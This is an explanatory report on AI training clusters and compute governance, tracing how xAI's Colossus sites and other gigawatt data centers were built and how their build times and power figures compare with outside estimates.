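# Fast-built AI training clusters and what they mean for compute governance

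## Training clusters and the idea of governing AI through computing power

A training cluster is a group of specialized computer chips joined by a network fast enough for them to train a single AI model together. The largest fill data centers that can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. In 2024 xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX, built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. NVIDIA (2024), which designed the chips, reported that the cluster was built in 122 days, while systems of this kind typically took many months to years.

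Compute governance is the proposal that governments observe or regulate AI development through these chips and data centers ("compute" means computing power). Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the main case for it in February 2024 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that computing hardware is easier to govern than anything else that goes into an AI model. Part of the appeal is that a hundred thousand chips in one place are hard to hide. Whether clusters of that size, built at that speed, make the most capable ("frontier") models easier to govern depends on four assumptions, which depend in turn on what the machines are and how people measure them.

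### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identified AI chips for its dataset of some 500 large systems by features including circuits dedicated to that multiplication, support for the short, low-precision numbers used in AI training, and very fast memory.

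Operators pack the chips into racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from a research group that tracks computing trends, describes a standard NVIDIA rack as a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about a tenth of that. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large cooling units outside the building.

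An AI data center, or site, is one or more neighboring buildings with a shared owner or operator that house such chips. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of these sites, treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them. A site may therefore hold several training clusters, or only part of one. (Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" more loosely, for any computing power that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart.)

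### Training a model and running it

A neural network's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training finds good values for them. In the main phase, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A second phase, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and has usually needed less computing power.

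Running a finished model is called inference, and a single copy needs little hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives round figures of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and a few to run it. Serving a billion users takes far more than a few GPUs because many copies have to run at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about half of the compute OpenAI used in 2025 to inference and the other half to research and training combined, so a building full of AI chips may not be training any models.

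The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. NVIDIA's H100, the chip most comparisons use as a reference, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. One H100 would therefore need about 8,000 years, which is why developers use so many chips at once. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month at full speed, though chips in real runs work well below that speed.

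Chips that share a training run have to exchange results at every step, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for them. The chips process different batches of data but adjust the same model, so they have to combine their results before moving on to the next step. A frontier model is also too big for one chip's memory, so developers split the model across chips, which then pass intermediate results to one another within each step.

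*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta handled communication delays for its Llama 4 models, on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs spread over several nearby buildings. Compared with two chips in the same rack, the delay in sending a message was 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. The engineers kept the exchanges that computation had to wait for among closely connected chips, and used the long links for traffic that could travel while the chips were doing other work. These delays are why developers have preferred to train in one place, or in a few buildings wired together at great expense. Inference is easier to spread out, because the messages are smaller and the work divides among groups of chips without the same bottleneck.

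### Units and conversions

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The size of a training run is described by its total FLOP. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s describes hardware, and is the number of these operations a machine can do each second.

Because sites use different chips, Epoch AI converts their speeds into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second in that format, but the figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the multiplications. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training doesn't use sparsity, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves the figure to 1,979 trillion.

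Electricity also comes in two versions. IT power is the peak that the computers can draw: chips, servers, storage and network. Facility power is the peak for the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI gets from chips to IT power by taking the power of a server per chip and adding 14 percent for the remaining equipment. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for other operators, to reach facility power. For 100,000 H100s, in servers that hold eight chips and draw 10.2 kilowatts (1.275 kilowatts per chip), the sums are these:

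| Conversion | Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Chips to FLOP/s | 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| FLOP/s to H100e | 1.98 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100e |
| FLOP/s to FLOP, for 30 days at peak speed | 1.98 × 10²⁰ × 2.59 million seconds = 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips to IT power | 100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 = 145 MW |
| IT power to facility power | 145 MW × 1.4 = 203 MW |

Published figures still need some care. Pilz and colleagues credit Colossus, by then doubled to 200,000 chips, with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, while the method in the table gives about 4 × 10²⁰. The figures differ because Pilz and colleagues counted 16-bit operations, which the chips perform at half the speed of the operations counted in the table. Power is not a reliable measure of compute either. Late in 2026 Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first by IT power, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e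 of compute. Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis project, had less power (946 megawatts) but more compute (1,112,000 H100e) because the two companies use different chips. H100e is also mainly a unit for training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that newer hardware can improve at inference by much more than its gain in FLOP/s.

### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, base their case on two claims. The first is that compute matters. The compute used to train notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and developers paid for it because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Skill at any particular task is less predictable, as they acknowledge. The second claim is that compute can be governed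 in a way that data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, cannot. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and they note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time.

They attribute this governability to four properties.

Compute is *detectable* because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in big buildings with heavy cooling and power equipment. The paper's example was machines that drew "up to dozens of megawatts", and clusters now draw far more, which makes the case for detectability much stronger. The paper also describes two limits. An operator could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, and finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing.

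Computing power is *excludable* because a developer must either possess the chips or rent time on them from someone who can always cut off access.

Computing power is *quantifiable*, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. The paper contrasts this with talent, which is hard to measure and which civil liberties rightly protect from much government control.

Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. This strengthens the other properties, because chips from a few factories are easier to count and withhold. More than two years later, Barnett still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated. The first three properties have become a standard formula, and *Hardware-Level Governance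 of AI Compute* (2026) repeats them almost word for word as the rationale for the whole approach.

Most industries answer for the harm their products do in use. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI during training because its use is too hard to police. A copy of a model runs on little hardware, and thieves can steal the weights of unreleased models. Regulators who want to be sure of reaching a dangerous model therefore have to do so during training, while it still needs a large cluster.

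Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. *Visibility* means knowing who is developing and deploying advanced AI. The methods they discuss include reading public information about data centers, requiring reports, keeping an international registry of chips, and monitoring workloads in ways that protect privacy. *Allocation* means changing who gets compute, for instance by subsidizing access for universities or pooling chips in a joint international project. *Enforcement* means using the hardware to ensure compliance with rules. For example, limits on the speed of connections between chips could stop buyers from assembling a cluster above a set size, and a risky training run could require the consent of several parties before it starts.

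Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these policies would be wise, and they warned of threats to privacy and of too much concentration of power. Some compute policies already existed, including American controls on chip exports to China and an executive order that tied reporting requirements to amounts of compute. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyzes a much stricter regime, in which states ban training runs above a threshold and move every sizable cluster into monitored data centers. Both a light reporting rule and an international ban require a government to know where the big clusters are and who is using them.

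### Four premises

Visibility here covers whether outsiders know that a site exists, how large it is, who uses it, and what for. They may know the first two but not the others. The argument that large, conspicuous clusters make frontier AI easier to govern has four premises. These draw on Sastry and colleagues, who do not set them out in this form.

1. **Developers train frontier models on very large clusters, so knowing the clusters shows who can train.** The word "can" matters. What a cluster reveals is training capacity, the compute a developer could put into one run, which may differ from the runs it makes. Sastry and colleagues propose that governments start from public information of this kind to identify who could build the most capable systems.

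2. **Outsiders can find these clusters and measure them.** Cooling equipment has to stand in the open air, where satellites can photograph it, and builders need permits and power connections that leave records. If the premise holds, a government can learn about clusters even in countries that tell it nothing.

3. **Governments can require companies to disclose what outsiders cannot see.** That is chiefly the user and the use. AI developers rent much of their compute, often under secret terms, and Epoch AI concedes that even a site it has analyzed perfectly may leave it unsure who uses the chips. Sastry and colleagues would have cloud companies identify their customers and report very large jobs.

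4. **The knowledge comes early enough to act on.** Everything here depends on warning time, the interval between the first sign of a cluster that outsiders can detect and its first large training run. Sastry and colleagues wrote of data centers as projects that involve "a complex permitting and power allocation process", which suggests a regulator with time to spare. Counting from the first bulldozer, a site that takes three years to build gives about three years' notice, and one that takes four months gives about four months. Late knowledge is worth much less than early knowledge, because a trained model no longer needs the cluster. Its owner can copy the weights and run them on a handful of chips elsewhere, and Barnett considers it prohibitively difficult to verify afterwards that every copy is gone.

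## How Colossus 1 was built and what 122 days measures

The four-month example is Colossus, called Colossus 1 since xAI started on a second. The investment firm BOND compared its 122 days with the 234 days it takes to build an average American house, though a note to BOND's chart acknowledges that Colossus 1 started from an existing factory building rather than bare ground. xAI has never published when the 122 days began, and there is some doubt about what was running when they ended.

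### An empty factory in Memphis

Musk looked for a vacant building after first hearing that a data center would take 18 to 24 months to build, according to *Colossus (supercomputer)*, Sizzltek Wiki's copy of the Wikipedia article. Memphis had one, a 750,000-square-foot (70,000-square-meter) factory formerly owned by the appliance maker Electrolux. Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, pitched the city to Musk by video on March 10, 2024, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*. The chamber says its staff took less than three weeks to line up partners and solve problems for xAI.

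Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a timeline based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, dates the start of construction to April 24, with a new road on the site. The public did not hear of the project until six weeks later, on June 5, the announcement date given in the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*. City council members told NPR (2024) that they had learned of it that day or the night before. Even then, Townsend would not tell reporters where the building was.

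The fullest description of the interior is Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024). Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the article, and Musk's team approved the visit, so it is better evidence of what the machine looks like than of how smoothly construction went. Each Supermicro rack holds 64 H100s in eight servers, with a coolant pump at the bottom. Eight racks form a group of 512 chips, and each of the four halls holds about 25,000. At 64 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips need about 1,560 racks. Supermicro supplied half the racks and Dell the other half, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps notes on large systems.

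The cooling suited a building not designed for computers. Liquid cools the chips, but fans still have to blow air over the memory and power supplies. xAI put a radiator on the back of each rack to remove the heat from that air, so it did not need to install large air handlers in the halls.

Crews worked on the power supply, the cooling and the computers at the same time. At least 16 gas turbines stood on the site by June 12, seven weeks after the road, according to a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee (Pallone, 2026). Kennedy, who was there during construction, saw teams moving huge power cables into place and attributed the speed to a "surge of experts" from different suppliers working together. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 chips were running on August 11, one hall's worth out of an eventual four.

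NVIDIA reports that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, but does not say how many chips took part. Training can start on one part of a machine while crews are still installing the rest. xAI then immediately began adding another 100,000 chips. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* repeats the company's claim that this doubling took roughly 92 more days.

### Power without waiting for the grid

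Epoch AI puts the peak IT power of the first 100,000 chips at 139 megawatts, but the factory's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists pieced together the site's grid supply from public statements by the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. In July 2024 the utility marked the existing 8-megawatt substation and a future 150-megawatt one on a satellite photograph. Lockwood adds that the equipment already serving the factory could have carried up to 50 megawatts.

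A customer who wants this much electricity normally has to wait for the utility to study the effect on its network and build the lines and substations. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the wait at more than five years in places like Virginia and PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. xAI instead brought in gas turbines on trailers, fed them from a 16-inch gas main, and generated its own electricity on site. Engineers call this "behind the meter" because the power never passes through the utility's meter. It moves the grid connection from the beginning of the project to the end.

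The 16 turbines that Pallone lists for June 2024 could generate 105 megawatts, about twice the old substation's maximum of 50. Together they gave xAI up to about 155 megawatts. That was enough to run the computers at their peak but not to cool them as well, which would have taken a total of between 167 and 195 megawatts on Epoch AI's usual allowances. So either more turbines arrived over the summer, or the cluster could not run at full power when it opened.

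By February 17, 2025 Epoch AI has 200,000 chips on the site and 278 megawatts of IT power. Yet its entry for March 6 describes the second substation as only "almost connected". If the old substation was still the only grid supply, at least 228 megawatts, or about four-fifths of what the computers could draw, had to come from xAI's own equipment. A photograph taken from an aircraft at the end of that month shows 35 turbines. (xAI had no air permits for them, which led to a long legal dispute.)

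The chips in a training run all pause at once to exchange results, so the whole site's power demand jumps and drops within milliseconds. Kennedy reports that these swings stressed the installation so much that xAI placed Tesla Megapacks, which are container-sized batteries, between the power supply and the servers to absorb them. Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks at the site by May 2025.

That same month, the utility said xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid, 142 of them through the new substation. It expected to supply another 150 megawatts in the fall through a third substation, which Epoch AI could see was connected to the building by February 2026. xAI had removed most of the turbines by then, having started dismantling them in 2025 after public complaints. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October 19, 2025, and Cleanview found the same number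 in May 2026.

Judging by these dates, the gas turbines saved xAI roughly eight months on the first half of the cluster and more on the second. Had xAI waited for the utility, it would have opened Colossus 1 in the spring of 2025, about a year after work started, with too little power for even the first 100,000 chips and their cooling. The saving is large, but far less than the five-year waits that Cleanview cites for other regions, because Memphis was a fairly quick place to get a grid connection.

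### When the 122 days began and ended

The 122-day figure comes from a post by Musk on September 2, 2024, reproduced in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024). Musk wrote that xAI had brought its 100,000-chip cluster online "this weekend" and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". He did not give a start date, but counting back 122 days from that weekend puts it in the first three days of May.

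Two later company statements partly clarify what the 122 days include. NVIDIA's release, which TechPowerUp (2024) reposted on October 29, applies the figure to the facility and the supercomputer together, so it covers building work as well as installing racks. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, uses the figure for bringing the "first cluster" online and adds that xAI did so by "repurposing the shell of an existing factory". Neither document gives a start date for the 122 days.

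The launch weekend Musk announced came 131 days after the new road that Epoch AI reported. That is only nine days longer than xAI's figure of 122, and xAI may have started counting when work began indoors. The 122-day figure seems about right as a measure of the time from the start of work on the site to the announced launch.

Other published dates fit less well. Pallone dates the start of construction to June 2024, and Hetzner writes that xAI chose the site only that month. Both probably mistook the public announcement for the start of the project. A June start would leave about three months before the launch, which matches Hetzner's headline but not the four months given in the post quoted under it.

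Some accounts put the launch in July. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that the 122-day build came online that month, which would require a start in March, when Townsend was still making his pitch. A smaller training run may well have begun in July, though. If 25,000 chips were running on August 11, the first racks had arrived by then, and training must have begun by August 30, given NVIDIA's figure of 19 days from first rack to training. A July run on the first few racks would fit those dates, but it would not have used 100,000 chips, because Colossus 1 was still a quarter of that size in mid-August. Epoch AI's list of record holders puts a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, first on August 11, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s.

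The September figure is also less certain than it looks. Epoch AI records 100,000 chips on the day of Musk's post, so its entry probably relies on the post and can't confirm it. Going from 25,000 to 100,000 chips in 22 days would have required xAI to start up about 3,400 chips, or more than 50 racks, every day. People in the industry doubted at the time that xAI had the electricity or the networking skill to run them all. On September 27, Semafor's *Musk’s new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* (2024) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that all 100,000 had come online at the same time earlier that week. If they were right, "online" at the start of September did not mean that all the chips were running together, and the complete machine took about five months, counting from the first road.

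Lockwood also mentions a rumor that the four halls were not designed to run as a single system. If so, Colossus 1 opened as four clusters of 25,000 chips, each much less useful for a very large training run. According to Epoch AI's record, xAI was reporting single jobs on more than 150,000 chips by February 2025. That would mean the enlarged cluster could run as a single system, but the claim is xAI's own and came five months after the launch.

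### Four clocks

"Build time" can refer to at least four intervals, each of a different length for Colossus 1. The table uses September 2, 2024 as the launch date.

| Clock | Start and finish | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to launch | Some day between the pitch of March 10 and the road of April 24, to the launch | 131 to 176 days |
| Construction start to first operation | April 24 to the launch, in Epoch AI's record | 131 days |
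| | Undated start to the launch, according to xAI | 122 days |
| First rack to first training | Undated, according to NVIDIA | 19 days |
| Launch to full capacity (200,000 chips) | The launch to February 17, 2025, in Epoch AI's record | 168 days |
| | Undated, according to xAI | About 92 days |

The second clock is shorter if a partial start counts as operation, since Epoch AI has the first 25,000 chips running after 109 days.

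xAI's figure of 92 days for doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips is much shorter than Epoch AI's. Counted from the launch, 92 days would end on December 3, 2024, eleven weeks before Epoch AI's date. NVIDIA described the doubling as under way in late October, so even 92 days from the start of that work would have ended by the end of January. xAI probably counted the time it took to install the chips, while Epoch AI waited for evidence that they were running. Epoch AI's February date is around the time Musk described the mix of chips and xAI reported the jobs on more than 150,000 of them. xAI expanded the site again in July 2025, 323 days after the launch, by adding 30,000 newer chips. This brought it to the 276,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic now rents.

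A fair comparison with other data centers has to measure the same period for both. The Federation of American Scientists says data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. That period corresponds to the first clock, on which Colossus 1 took at most 176 days, so xAI was at least three to five times as fast as the norm. Dividing 18 to 30 months by 122 days instead gives a ratio of 4.5 to 7.5, which overstates xAI's speed because the 122 days exclude the weeks before construction. SpaceX's prospectus compares the 122 days with a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt "greenfield" data center, meaning one built on undeveloped land. Colossus 1 was larger than 100 megawatts, but it was not a greenfield project.

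### What another builder could copy

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the first Colossus as "erected from scratch in 122 days". That is wrong, because it was built in an existing Electrolux factory. The Federation of American Scientists divides data center construction into eight stages: clearing the site, planning the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. The factory already had the foundations, frame, roof and cladding, which matters for anyone who wants to use the 122 days as a forecast.

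One of the Federation's case studies illustrates how long those stages can take. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, broke ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman in October 2024. Satellite images show the foundations still incomplete in April 2025 and the roof well advanced, though apparently not finished, in November. Khazna had by then spent 13 months building a shell, whereas xAI had one from the first day. Khazna may have been slow, and a company in a hurry could surely build faster, but adding even half that time to xAI's project would have more than doubled the 122 days.

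The factory also had a gas main and a working substation, and a large gas-fired power plant stood across the street. Many warehouses are big enough for 100,000 chips, but far fewer have all of this next to them, so the existing building is the hardest part of the project to repeat.

The work inside is much easier to copy. Anyone who can pay can get identical racks with radiators on their doors, batteries to smooth power swings, and crews working in parallel. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 100,000 chips at $5.3 billion. The builder also needs the chips on time. In 2024 several larger companies were competing for H100s, and Hetzner notes that xAI got a head start by taking some that NVIDIA had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. A developer without a sister company to borrow from might have had no chips to install by day 122.

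On-site gas falls in between. Cleanview calls xAI the first major data center project to rely on it and says that many companies have since adopted similar strategies. The method requires a gas supply, a regulator who will allow the turbines, and the turbines, which have become scarce. Solaris, the main company renting turbines to xAI, had committed 67 percent of its order book to xAI. According to *Elon*, an online summary of an interview, Musk has complained that manufacturers are backlogged to 2030 because only three companies worldwide cast the specialized blades and vanes. Builders who adopt the method late may have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection.

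xAI also had local help in Memphis. ProPublica found that the chamber of commerce set up a five-member team to give xAI what the chamber called "round-the-clock concierge service", and that the chamber also managed xAI's public relations. The mayor and the utilities knew about the project before most of the council did. A builder can't count on the same support in another city.

xAI has repeated the formula at least once. For Colossus 2 it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet elsewhere in Memphis and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, put the gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster.

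## How long the gigawatt sites that followed took

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that five American sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power in the first seven months of 2026: Colossus 2; Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana; OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas; Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio; and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Fayetteville, Georgia. A gigawatt is about five times what the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 needed, including cooling. By late November 2026, three of the five sites had probably reached a gigawatt, each two to four months later than forecast.

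### How Epoch AI dates a construction site

Epoch AI looks for three milestones. The first is the start of construction, which it dates to the earliest evidence of land clearing or building in satellite images or local permits. The second is first operation, dated to the first indication that a building is drawing power for its computers. The third is the date the whole site first reaches 1 GW of facility power, even if more buildings are still to come.

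The start of construction is the easiest date to see, because low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days when the weather is clear. First operation is harder to date because the computers are hidden inside the building. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins work 150 days after its roof is complete, which is how long builders typically take to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits until it sees that equipment before counting the building as operational.

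Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts Buildings 1 to 7 as operational from June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits those seven buildings. Building 11 had its roof by May 10, 2025, so under the rule alone it would count as operational from October 7. But crews were still installing generators in late September, so Epoch AI made an exception and counted it from December 23, 227 days after the roof was complete.

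Other clues are more improvised. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats neatly parked cars around a building as a sign that construction is over. It dates the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May 2026, two months after they looked finished, because Oracle, which owns the chips, said in April that only 200 megawatts were running. For Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the best evidence is infrared drone video from August 2026, in which the roof vents of four halls glowed and those of two others did not. Company statements are of limited help because some companies call a site operational when it has electricity and others when its computers are online.

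Epoch AI's site timelines now give IT power. The last column below gives outcomes in facility power, calculated by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for Amazon and by 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. Months in brackets count from the start of construction.

| Site | Construction start | First operation | 1 GW, forecast in November 2025 | 1 GW, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 28, 2025 | Oct 19, 2025 (8) | February 2026 | June 2026 (15) |
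| New Carlisle | Feb 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 (16) | January 2026 | March 2026 (25) |
| Stargate Abilene | May 31, 2024 | Sept 26, 2025 (16) | July 2026 | November 2026, estimated (29) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 9, 2023 | Oct 14, 2025 (30) | March 2026, borderline | Not reached |
| Prometheus | Apr 14, 2022 | Sept 20, 2025 (41) | May 2026 | Not reached |

These dates are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. New Carlisle's March figure works out to 1,092 megawatts of facility power. If the true number was 10 percent lower, the site didn't reach one gigawatt until October.

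xAI's lead is still too large to be an artifact of the dating, and most of it came before first operation. Colossus 2 went from cleared land to running computers in half the time that New Carlisle and Abilene took. From there to a gigawatt, the three sites needed 8, 9 and 13 months. Part of the head start was again an existing building, the warehouse that xAI bought in Memphis. Ontiveros and colleagues, who start the clock a week later than Epoch AI, credit xAI with installing 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, against 15 months at Abilene. The sites also opened at different sizes, from 103 megawatts of IT power at Abilene to 398 at New Carlisle, where Amazon had seven buildings ready at once.

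SpaceX claims a much shorter time of 91 days for bringing Colossus 2 online, according to its prospectus as quoted in *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. If the site first operated on the date Epoch AI gives, those 91 days began on July 20, 2025, almost five months after crews began clearing the land. SpaceX probably started counting when it began installing equipment, so the figure isn't comparable even with its own 122 days for Colossus 1, which seem to run from about the start of work on the site.

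For the two slowest sites, by contrast, the count starts too early. The developer QTS announced the Fayetteville campus in August 2022 under the name Project Excalibur, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) describes QTS as a company that leases computer storage space to a variety of tenants. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), Prometheus began as a conventional data center site in 2017 and changed course in 2025. The 30 and 41 months in the table therefore include work on projects that were not yet AI training clusters, at least in their present form, so they are poor evidence of how long a determined company needs.

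### Forecasts against outcomes

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the sites it tracked to take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The three sites that reached a gigawatt took between 1.3 and 2.4 years, but the sites expected to take longest may still be unfinished.

Fairwater Atlanta fell short of a gigawatt rather than being delayed. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 636 megawatts of IT power since June 2026, or at most about 890 megawatts for the whole facility, and projects no further growth. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft is the tenant.

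Prometheus is late. Epoch AI estimates that 471 megawatts of IT power were running there at the end of August 2026. On Epoch's current projections, the site will reach a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2027, depending on how much power is allowed for cooling. That is 8 to 14 months after the original forecast.

Epoch AI also overestimated how much capacity was already running at some sites. An earlier table listed Prometheus as the world's largest site on May 28, 2026, with about 760,000 H100e. The current timeline gives it 419,000 at that date. One version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts Abilene at 0.6 gigawatts in April, from four buildings. Another version, by Stewart and Cottier (2026), gives 0.3, which fits Oracle's statement about 200 megawatts of running equipment. In both cases, Epoch AI mistakenly assumed that computers were running in buildings that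 looked nearly ready.

The number of gigawatt sites also depends on whether one counts IT power or facility power. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts of IT power, Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. Only New Carlisle exceeded a gigawatt of IT power, but all three were gigawatt sites by facility power. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* incorrectly describes Epoch AI's gigawatt milestone as a measure of IT power. It also notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts, ranks the same sites in a different order. An Epoch AI update, apparently from the first days of December, moves Colossus 2 into first place with 1,246 megawatts of IT power.

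### The gigawatt Musk announced in January

In January 2026 Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational, was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Teslarati repeated this as fact. Hardwareluxx, a German hardware site, added that the first gigawatt of capacity consisted of about 550,000 NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips.

Epoch AI lists a much smaller machine on the site that month, with 278,000 H100e and 239 megawatts of IT power, unchanged since October. The H100e count doubled to 556,000 in early April and doubled again to 1,112,000 by mid-June.

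The 550,000 chips and the 556,000 H100e are different quantities. Each of the new chips is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so Epoch AI's April figure of 556,000 H100e corresponds to about 220,000 chips and its January figure to 110,000. A cluster of 550,000 of the new chips would come to about 1.4 million H100e, which is what Epoch AI had forecast for Colossus 2 at some point in 2026.

A gigawatt is a reasonable figure for that larger cluster. SpaceX's prospectus gives about 210 megawatts of "compute power" for the first 110,000 chips and 220 for the next 110,000. At that rate, 550,000 chips need nearly 1.1 gigawatts, not counting cooling. However, only about a fifth of those chips were running in January.

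Neither cooling nor electricity supply at Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt, so neither explains Musk's claim if he meant something other than running chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch AI's finding that the site had about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's post, which appears in 3DTested's copy of the article, added that this could not support 550,000 chips at full power even in winter. SemiAnalysis estimates that the site could generate only 0.4 gigawatts of electricity that month.

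The two Memphis sites together come closer to a gigawatt. The prospectus claims about 1.0 gigawatt for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined, and Take a Look at This, a website that summarizes the filing, dates that figure to the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 340 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2's 239 megawatts brought the total to 579 in January, or roughly 810 including cooling. By April 6, the IT total was 830 megawatts. The claim of a gigawatt across both sites was therefore roughly true by the end of the quarter, particularly if SpaceX counted chips it had installed but not yet switched on. But the prospectus also calls the gigawatt cluster "coherent", and two sites in different parts of Memphis are not obviously one cluster.

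Later disclosures make Epoch AI's account more credible. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, cites the company's quarterly report, which put "nameplate compute draw", the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each draws, at 1.4 gigawatts on June 30, 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites that month add up to 1.29 gigawatts, within about a tenth of the company's figure. Heffernan also quotes a September 25 post in which Musk said Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. The total, 550,000 chips, matches the number given with the gigawatt claim eight months earlier.

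Most likely, Musk announced the first phase as planned when only a fifth of it was working. The cluster reached a gigawatt of facility power between April and mid-June, close to the May date in Epoch AI's reply to Musk. The claim was three to five months early, and a rival or regulator who took it literally in January would have overestimated the cluster's facility power by a factor of about three and its number of chips by a factor of about five.

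### Where builders save time

Meta's older data centers were three-story, H-shaped buildings cooled by outside air, and they took about two years to build. According to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on Meta's Project Prometheus* (2025), xAI's 122-day build prompted Meta to switch to simple tent-like halls. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* puts the traditional timeline at four years and the tents at months. The four-year figure may include planning. Meta also leased space from other data center companies in the area and connected everything into one cluster.

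The tents are faster to build but less efficient, so a company that is short of power can run fewer computers in them. In Meta's old design, cooling and losses added less than 10 percent to the computers' power consumption, so a gigawatt from the grid could run more than 900 megawatts of computers. With a 30 percent overhead, which Epoch AI considered typical in 2025, the same supply runs about 770 megawatts.

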